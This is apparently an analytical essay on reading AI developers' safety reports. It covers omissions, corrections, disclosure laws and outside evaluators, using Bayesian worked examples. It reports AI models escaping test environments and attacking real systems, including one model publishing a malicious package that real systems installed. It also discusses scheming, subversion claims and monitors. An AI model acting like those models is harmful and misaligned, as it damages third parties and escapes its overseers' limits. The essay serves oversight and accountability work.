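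The delay of Mythos is one of Amodei's strongest examples. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had models of this class in February but limited them to a small group working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei thinks this gave up much of a several-month lead. A careless company would have had little reason to wait that long, although even it would want to avoid the lawsuits and bans that could have followed from releasing a hacking tool too early. Mowshowitz suspects that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several of the nine cases, in ways the public can't always see.

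Anthropic's biology filters also pass Spence's test fairly well. Biologists joke about how strict the filters are, and rivals use them as a selling point, so Anthropic loses business for as long as it keeps them running. Holding to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its clash with the Pentagon was also expensive, as was refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

Support for export controls is weaker evidence, because the controls handicap Chinese competitors and a careless American developer might want them too. OpenAI has stopped supporting them, however, so the benefit is evidently not obvious to every developer. Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, can be read in two ways. Amodei says that backing regulation was politically risky. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that David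 Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture". On that view, Anthropic wanted rules that suited it and sacrificed nothing by supporting them. But the accusation came from the White House, and a public quarrel with the government is itself a disadvantage.

Amodei's list also includes a policy essay, which is mostly claims a developer could make without meaning them, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund, which is generous but is little evidence about safety. A company can turn down a government contract on principle and still leave a bad result out of a report, so only the last item, Anthropic's long reports and system cards, bears directly on whether Anthropic tells readers what it knows.

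Calvin's first four items are an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude's lead role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei says these are ordinary business and predate his September call for a slower pace. Any company that wants to stay at the frontier would do much the same, so the items don't help to separate careful companies from careless ones. They do count against the idea that Anthropic would slow down on its own.

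Calvin's next two complaints are stronger. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. A separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defends both as necessary flexibility. He may be right, but a binding promise is informative because a careless company would find it harder to keep. Whatever its intentions, Anthropic gave up a way to distinguish itself from such companies when it dropped the promise.

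Amodei concedes that the company could have better handled the three remaining items, which are a letter to Congress, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft translated published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) rejects that defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company has since promised to revise the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.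 The draft is more revealing than a policy essay because Anthropic didn't write it to impress the public, though whoever leaked it also chose what to disclose.

The letter matters most to a reader of safety reports because in it Anthropic made a favourable claim about safety evidence that it later walked back. Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

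Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's. But neither man chose his nine items at random, and anyone who looks can find nine good decisions and nine bad ones at a company that makes thousands a year. The expensive items make it hard to believe that Anthropic is indifferent to safety, but they are much weaker evidence that its reports are complete. Its corrections are a better guide to whether they are.

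### August: the February verdict

Anthropic raised two of its ratings from "very low" to "low" in the August report, but only the one for known kinds of biological and chemical weapons corrected the February report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic revised its view of the risk its models had posed *in February* because it had since discovered that its filters were not running on the contractors' platforms. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating citing incidents in cybersecurity tests, and left the February figure unchanged. It said its own arguments probably still supported "very low", and staff disagreed about the decision, according to Claude's review of the report.

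A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, many without adequate screening. Anthropic later had a model search every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

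So the gap probably did no harm, but the February report had been wrong. Anthropic wrote that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and no reader could have noticed the omission, since the company hadn't noticed it either. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist, and readers have good reason to believe this.

### September: the fourth break-in

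In its September correction, Anthropic added a fourth incident to the three from July and withdrew its explanation of the first three. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic later reran the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the reruns, it often carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

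A correction like this deserves more credit when nothing forced it. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid, publishing 80% of the serious faults it finds, or guarded, publishing 20%. An unforced admission is four times as likely from the candid developer, so the reader's belief in its candour rises from 50% to 80%. But if an outsider is about to find the fault anyway, a guarded developer might publish 60% of the time, and belief rises only to 57%. The September admission was closer to this second case, since METR was about to receive the transcripts. July's announcement also had a prompt, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came nine days after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. The admission about the filter gap deserves more credit because the gap would have been easier to hide, as there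 was no log of what had passed through.

The much wider search that followed found the four known break-ins again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that finds half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that finds 80% would do so 41% of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find than unknown ones.

After both corrections, a reader should trust Anthropic more to report what it knows but be less confident that it knows everything important.

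All four corrected statements had erred in the company's favour: the February rating, the July count, the July explanation, and the answer about training pressure that Anthropic gave METR in 2025. That would happen only about 6% of the time if honest errors were equally likely to go either way, but they aren't, because a fault that nobody has noticed always makes a safety report too favourable. Even a scrupulous company will therefore mostly be correcting claims that were too favourable. Anthropic leaned slightly the other way when it rated misalignment higher than its own arguments required. Readers can expect the next report to be somewhat too optimistic as well, even if they don't suspect dishonesty.

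### Do sceptical readers punish candour?

One objection to reading reports sceptically is that it does the most harm to the company that reveals the most. Anthropic published a list of embarrassing faults and got headlines about rising risk. Its rivals got no such headlines, and The Next Web notes that none of them has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

Developers do get penalised for admitting faults, by readers who hold the published faults against them and assume there are few others. Suppose developer A has 10 serious faults, finds 6 of them and publishes 5, while developer B has 20, finds 4 and publishes 1. Anyone who counts admissions will rank B as five times safer, although it has twice as many faults. A reader who already assumed that both companies had plenty of faults would not think much worse of A for listing some of them, and would still think badly of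 B.

Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He therefore took the report as a moderately good sign, provided that the company wasn't leaving out the worst. He also found its arguments for safety weaker than he had expected, and was inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". Disclosing the faults should not excuse them, because the filters were still off for eleven months.

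One developer's admission should also affect opinions of developers that have admitted nothing. Suppose a reader thinks that either 10% or 50% of developers have a gap like the one in Anthropic's filters, and considers the two figures equally likely. The chance that any particular developer has such a gap is then 30%. Once the reader learns that one developer has it, the 50% figure becomes five times as likely as the 10% figure, and the chance for the next developer rises to 43%. Anthropic has urged other developers to look for the same problems, but until they report what they found, the reader has no reason to go back to 30%.

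Counts of admitted faults are comparable only if companies search equally hard and publish by the same rule. This also applies to one company's counts at two dates. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four between July and September 2026, but the fourth had happened in January, so the rise came from better searching rather than worse models. Using the same outside test for every company, such as SecureBio's biology prompts, avoids much of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models in July, and ten of the runs led to unauthorised action against real targets. Of the 19 separate actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader would still need the number of runs for each model before concluding that Mythos was more than eight times as bad.

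### When the same companies report again and again

A company that publishes a safety report every few months has a reason to be honest that a one-time seller lacks. Economists had trouble showing this formally, because in a series of dealings with a known end, nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small amount of doubt about what one player wants is enough to make reputations worth building early on. Even a calculating developer may therefore behave like a candid one for years.

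Suppose being believed is worth 1 to a developer for each future report, and after each report there is a 90% chance that another will follow. Future belief is then worth 9 in total (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on). If a developer caught hiding a bad result loses all of that, a 50% chance of being caught means an expected loss of 4.5, and the developer will hide a result only if hiding it is worth more than that. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected loss is 0.9, less than the value of being believed once.

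A good record of disclosing ordinary faults is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer would disclose an extraordinary one. If a result could halt the release of its best model or sink a share sale, the developer might gain more by hiding it than it could ever lose in credibility. A higher chance of discovery protects readers better than a long record does, and outside reviewers can raise that chance before they have read anything, as METR did with the fourth break-in.

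## Which rules and outside checks make an omission easier to read?

A developer is less likely to hide a bad result if somebody may find it later, but readers usually can't even tell whether there was a result to hide. Laws, registers, review contracts and independent tests can each restore one or two of the conditions for unravelling, for example by letting readers know that a result exists or letting somebody check it.

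### Duties to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Readers can therefore tell whether a large developer assessed a new model for catastrophic risk.

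The law allows redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe and justify each one in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed, and the text is preserved for an investigator. But the rule covers only passages that the developer wrote and then cut. A developer can avoid it by summarising evidence without ever putting the evidence itself in the document, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 chapter on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

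New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, including at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing which samples to show. The public doesn't receive these samples, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access,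 but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

These rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work. Most drug trial sponsors missed the legal deadline for posting results, which is a reason not to assume that AI developers will comply fully.

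### What a penalty does to silence

Dye's model can show how much enforcement matters. In the earlier case, a quarter of developers have no result and safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose hiding a result now carries an expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, measured on the same scale as readers' ratings. A developer then hides a result only if the rating readers give a silent developer, minus the expected penalty, is higher than the result.

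| Expected penalty | Developers hide results below | Readers' estimate after silence | Silent developers with nothing to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |

As the penalty rises, silence becomes less suspicious, because more of the silent developers really have nothing to report. This is useful if the penalty is real, but a law that nobody enforces can leave trusting readers worse off than no law. Suppose readers assume perfect enforcement and rate silent developers' models at 0.5, but nobody enforces the law. Developers then hide everything below 0.5, and the silent developers' models actually average 0.35.

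California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the main duties. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the European fines are large enough to matter much by themselves. In California and New York, a developer probably has more to fear from the publicity than from the fine.

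SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power over deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It was reportedly seeking documents on incidents and safeguards. A subpoena lets an investigator compare a company's public assurances with its files, so a company that gives a false assurance risks being found out.

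Under the FTC's long-standing policy, an omission can also be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. This is mainly a risk for companies that tell half-truths, since a company that says nothing about a hazard is harder to accuse. A company's lawyers may well advise it to make fewer claims as a result. The language models in *Verification Required* responded to checking in a similar way, inventing less and leaving out more.

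### Registering tests before the results

If a developer publicly lists the tests it will run, the number of attempts it will allow and the score that would change its decision, readers know what the report should contain. They can then tell a missing result from a test the developer never thought of, and the developer can't move the threshold towards the score unnoticed.

Much of the evidence that this works comes from drug-trial registers, and some comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept before the researchers have any results. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so selective reporting may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains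 a substantial part.

AI developers are partly committed to the risk thresholds they set. The EU code requires signatories to define in advance what levels of risk they would accept, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds. They can still move a threshold, as Anthropic did before its August report, but under SB 53 they must publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

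There is no comparable register of AI tests, and one would be easier to cheat than a drug register. A company can't secretly give a drug to 500 patients and then register the trial, but an AI developer could run a test overnight, look at the score and register the test the next morning. If a dangerous model passes any given test 20% of the time and its developer privately runs ten, it will pass two on average, and the developer could register only those. Using the earlier pass rates, two passes on tests registered before they were run would favour "safe" by about 20 to 1, but two passes picked this way are almost no evidence of safety.

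A better arrangement is for an outside body to hold the test questions and record every attempt. If the test's content must stay secret, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan and show the plan to a reviewer later. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would change if anyone altered a word.

### When a reader gains nothing by committing

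Readers can also commit in advance to how they will judge what is disclosed. A regulator might promise to go easy on developers that admit bad results, hoping that more will do so. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) examined such promises in *Evidence Games*. In their model, a sender can show all or part of its evidence but can't fake any. The sender wants the highest possible rating, whatever the truth, while the reader wants the rating to match the truth. They found that a reader who responds sensibly to whatever evidence arrives does just as well as one who commits to a rating rule beforehand.

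In a simple example, 60 of 100 developers have no result, and their models are worth 5 out of 10 on average. Another 20 have good results and models worth 8, and the last 20 have bad results and models worth 2. Without any promises, the developers with good results publish and are rated 8. The other 80 stay silent, and readers rate them at their average of (60 × 5 + 20 × 2) ÷ 80, or 4.25.

Suppose the reader could announce a rating rule instead. Anyone with a bad result can pretend to have none, so the rule has to rate an admission at least as high as silence. That excludes the ideal ratings, which are 5 for developers without results and 2 for those with bad ones. The best the reader can do is give both groups the same rating, and the one with the smallest squared error is the average across both groups, again 4.25. Developers with bad results will then admit them, but only because the reader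 has agreed not to act on the admissions.

The result assumes that a sender that would get the same rating either way leans towards telling the whole truth. It also assumes that, for any mixture of senders, one rating is best for the reader, who does steadily worse as the rating moves away from it in either direction. Most importantly for AI, it assumes that the sender's evidence is fixed from the start. When the developer chooses its own tests, commitment does help, as in the earlier example of a regulator that got a harder test by raising its threshold from 80% to 95%.

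An admission may also be useful beyond the rating. If a developer admits that its monitoring failed, rivals can check their own, and the regulator can require a fix. This is the best argument for treating reported incidents leniently, and the model doesn't weaken it, because the reader in the model can only rate.

### What the reviewer's contract allows

An outside reviewer can check what the developer published and tell readers whether other evidence exists. How well this works depends on the reviewer's contract.

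| Review | Could the company block publication? | What could it remove? | What could readers learn about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot study of four companies, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently beforehand | Non-public information about itself | Only those METR judged highly relevant |
| METR's review of Anthropic on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Anything | That there were none |
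| METR's review of Anthropic on automated research, 5 November 2026 | No veto under the October terms | Non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo says it will publish two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions |

METR disclosed several weaknesses in its pilot. Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the release of its information. METR also wrote that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that its redaction statement did not reflect these removals. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.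 METR stands by its conclusions, but a redaction statement from that pilot means only that nothing METR considered important was missing.

Letting companies withdraw silently may have been the most damaging concession. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers would criticise half of all companies, that 30% of companies join, and that 60% of those facing criticism withdraw, compared with 10% of the others. If readers see a company withdraw, there is an 86% chance that the reviewers would have criticised it. If it withdraws silently, readers can't distinguish it from the companies that never joined, and the chance falls to 55%. The concession may still have been worth making if no company would have taken part without it.

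Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators improved in October. Its post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues because they had started it before this announcement.

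OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. METR will be able to set its own priorities within an agreed scope, which is OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contracting.

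Under an unusual term in Apollo's contract, its staff can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Such a refusal is much easier to interpret than ordinary silence, because readers know that somebody put a particular point to the company and that the company chose not to confirm it. Ignorance is then an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the answer is bad or that disclosing it would have other drawbacks, although the company might also decline because an employee had got something wrong.

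AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks for stricter terms than these. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, direct contact with company boards, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. It would let companies redact findings only to protect critical interests, and only through a time-limited process, so that they could not delay an unwelcome report indefinitely. Several signatories work for organisations that do such evaluations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in the terms, but they also know where the existing ones fail.

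### Evidence or verdicts

Giving a reviewer better access doesn't automatically give readers better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. If a reviewer spends three months inside a company and then publishes only the words "low risk", the weight of that verdict depends entirely on how good and how independent readers think the reviewer is.

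Cotra, who works at METR, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which legal and competitive barriers make hard to discuss in private. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from haste than company staff, could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra finds the companies' safety claims too vague to verify, so she would rather investigators generate new evidence.

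Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, by making developers' claims precise enough to check. It lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models subverting their developers: training did not reward subversion, strong tests did not find it, no model attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A fixed list makes an omission easy to notice. If a developer makes the first two claims but not the third, any reader can ask why. The list would help less with a danger that nobody has thought of, for which Cotra's open-ended investigations are more promising. The two approaches are compatible, and METR found Anthropic's wrong answer about training pressure in 2025 by using a checklist and then asking for details.

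Cotra admits that publishing the evidence has limits. METR described its methods in its report on an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, but it did not release its prompts or code. In the November assessment of Anthropic, most of the best evidence stayed secret. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), even within METR only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model. Their colleagues may therefore be unable to check their judgment.

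### How independent is METR?

Readers who have to rely on a reviewer's verdict need to know whether the reviewer is free to give an unwelcome one. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces money to METR from Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges says some of this money came through a $10 million grant from a RAND programme, but admits there is no proof that anyone intended the RAND money for METR.

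METR's lack of power may be the most serious objection for readers, though Gyges considers it the least. One reader commented under METR's account of its pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

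METR has answers to some of these criticisms. It says that it has taken no funding from AI companies, can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, and discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. It names more than a dozen donors, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing any one donor. Its website lists 25 technical staff, far fewer than Anthropic's thousands but enough for the reviews it has published. METR has also disclaimed the role that Gyges says it can't fill. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

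The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published, including its harsh criticism of Anthropic's misalignment report in October, which a reviewer beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to have written. But METR's account of the pilot shows that it decided not to make some criticisms, and readers don't see those.

Suppose an unbiased reviewer calls the risk low for 90% of low-risk models and 20% of the rest, so that a favourable verdict is 4.5 times as likely for a low-risk model as for any other. If friendship or fear of losing access leads the reviewer to turn a third of its unfavourable verdicts into favourable ones, those figures rise to 93% and 47%, and the ratio falls to 2. The remaining unfavourable verdicts are just as strong evidence as before, as with Claude's criticism in its review of Anthropic. Someone who accepts most of what Gyges says should therefore discount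 METR's reassurances but still take its objections seriously. The discount should be smaller wherever METR publishes enough evidence for others to reach the conclusion on their own, which is another reason to support what Cotra wants.

Hiring more reviewers would help only if they don't share the same friends, funders and methods. The field's problems extend beyond METR. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports wide doubts about the independence of evaluators in general and the state of their science.

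### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Readers can learn something from a company's response to a finding that they don't learn from its report. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations released between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

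The 86% is better read as the share of findings after which the public can't tell what happened, not the share that companies ignored. The study counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding, and companies often fix things without saying why. Anthropic corrected many of the problems in METR's 2025 draft before either document came out, and nobody outside would have known if METR hadn't mentioned it. Companies could easily close this gap, because most of the findings are already public and a developer would seldom reveal a secret by saying it had fixed a problem.

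### Sources the developer doesn't control

Anyone can test a released model, and the developer can't choose which of those results are published. Such tests can reveal abilities the developer failed to bring out, as happened with Meta's cyberattack tests. But they can't show how many times the developer ran its own tests, how a model behaved during training, or what an unreleased model can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

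Independent testers also often depend on the developer's tolerance. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations since 2023. Only three had no company involvement, and all three tested Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. To test a closed model, testers need an account, which the company can suspend. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* reviewed the policies of seven companies and found that many of them block the kinds of request a safety researcher would want to make. A lack of critical outside tests is therefore less reassuring for a closed model than for an open one.

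Even a break-in at another organisation may stay hidden if the developer doesn't disclose it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and compromised outside systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for disclosing this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents.

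Government bodies can run tests that ordinary customers can't. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested models with their safeguards off and published results that embarrassed the developer. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, so in principle it can require a test that a developer would rather skip. But governments may keep their findings secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn which companies the US government's testing framework covers, what criteria it uses or who the evaluators are. A secret government test may still stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't help the public interpret a gap in a safety report.

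Employees can sometimes see how a developer chose what to disclose, because they know which runs the team discarded and which paragraphs it cut from the final draft. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not protect staff who talk to journalists, so what a whistleblower reveals may reach a regulator but not the public. Private contracts have also discouraged employees from speaking. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. During that time, former employees' silence was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

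David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. At a large company, one public resignation among many senior staff is weak evidence that the company is badly run. Suppose each of 20 senior safety staff has a 5% chance of resigning with a public complaint in a given year if the company is well run, and a 15% chance if it is badly run. The chance of at least one such resignation is then 64% at the well-run company and 96% at the badly run one, a ratio of only 1.5. For any one post chosen in advance, the ratio is 3. A reader who wanted to know whether safety reports were honest would have chosen Robinson's post before almost any other,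 so the ratio for his resignation should be close to 3. But his criticism of the culture doesn't identify a missing result, and a regulator with the power to demand drafts of the reports could learn much more from them.

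## How does a reader get from a report to a judgment of risk?

A reader who has a likelihood ratio for each test result, omission and outside review can multiply the ratios to reach a single judgment, as long as each ratio allows for the evidence already counted. The example below applies the whole process to an invented safety report. Its probabilities are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

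### One report, from claim to estimate

Suppose a company releases a model and reports that the risk of serious cyberattacks is low. It says that the model passed a hacking test and that an outside reviewer agreed with the conclusion.

The reader first needs to turn "low risk" into a claim that is either true or false. It could mean that the model can't carry out an attack, or that it can but safeguards would stop it, and these need different evidence. The wording can also change the answer. METR accepted Anthropic's "low" rating for automated research but thought, from the same evidence, that the models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. In this example, the claim is that the model, with its safeguards off, could not break into a typical company's network without human help, and "dangerous" means that it could.

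Before reading on, the reader writes down how likely danger seems and what evidence a good report would contain. This comes first because people with a document in front of them tend to think only about what is in it, as Enke's participants did. Suppose the reader starts at 10%, based on similar models, and expects a hacking test, the number of attempts, a record of any break-ins during the company's own use of the model, and an outside review. The company's last two reports included the record of break-ins, but the new one omits both that and the number of attempts. METR's June 2026 progress report also lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the things it considers.

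The reader then estimates how probable each observation would be from a dangerous model and from a safe one.

| What the reader learns | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 10% |
| The model passed, in up to five attempts | 67% | 100% | 6.9% |
| The record of break-ins is missing | 50% | 25% | 13.0% |
| A reviewer who ran its own tests agrees | 40% | 90% | 6.2% |

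The first pair of figures comes from the earlier calculation of how much evidence a pass provides when the developer can retry. The second pair allows for innocent omissions. A company with a safe model may leave out the record to save space, or because it didn't search its logs properly, which is how Anthropic missed its fourth break-in. A company with a dangerous model could omit the record for the same reasons, but it also has a motive to hide it.

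The odds are 1/9 × 0.67 × 2 × 0.44, or about 0.066, which is a probability of 6.2%. A reader who took the pass at face value (20% against 90%) and ignored everything else would have reached 2.4%.

Now suppose the reviewer ran no tests and relied on the company's own documents. That reviewer might agree with the company's favourable finding for 80% of dangerous models instead of 40%. The final estimate is then 11.7%, up from the reader's initial 10%. Every sentence in the report was favourable, but the reader is still slightly more worried than before, because the pass and the review were too weak to make up for the missing record.

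The reader should then change the guesses one at a time to see which matter. With the independent reviewer, starting at 5% gives 3.0% and starting at 20% gives 13.0%. If the company made only one attempt, the result is 2.1%, and if it made ten, 8.1%. If the omission is no more likely when the model is dangerous, the result is 3.2%, and if it is four times as likely, 11.7%. The most useful question to ask this company is therefore whether it ran the test only once. If the company could prove that it did, the reader's estimate would fall by two thirds.

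### Counting the same evidence twice

The reviewer's 40% is the chance that it would agree with the company about a dangerous model, given that the model had already passed the company's test and the company had already left out the record. If the reviewer only reads the company's account of that test, its agreement adds little evidence, because whatever misled the company will probably mislead the reviewer too.

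*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study of how to weigh evidence for consciousness in AI, cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but worse than two newspapers that each sent a reporter. A reviewer with only the developer's files is like a second newspaper relying on the same wire report. Such a reviewer can still find weak arguments, as METR did in May 2026 and Jurkovic and colleagues did that October. The example therefore uses 80% against 90%, which gives the reviewer's agreement some weight.

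Several tests by one developer raise the same problem. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for sources whose errors follow a bell curve, with equal spread and a correlation of ρ between any two:

*k* such sources are worth *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones

If the errors in ten tests have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same team wrote them and the model recognises them by the same clues, the tests are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ 5.5). A hundred such tests would be equivalent to just under 2, and no number of them would reach 2. People tend to overlook this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which people treated agreement between overlapping sources as independent confirmation.

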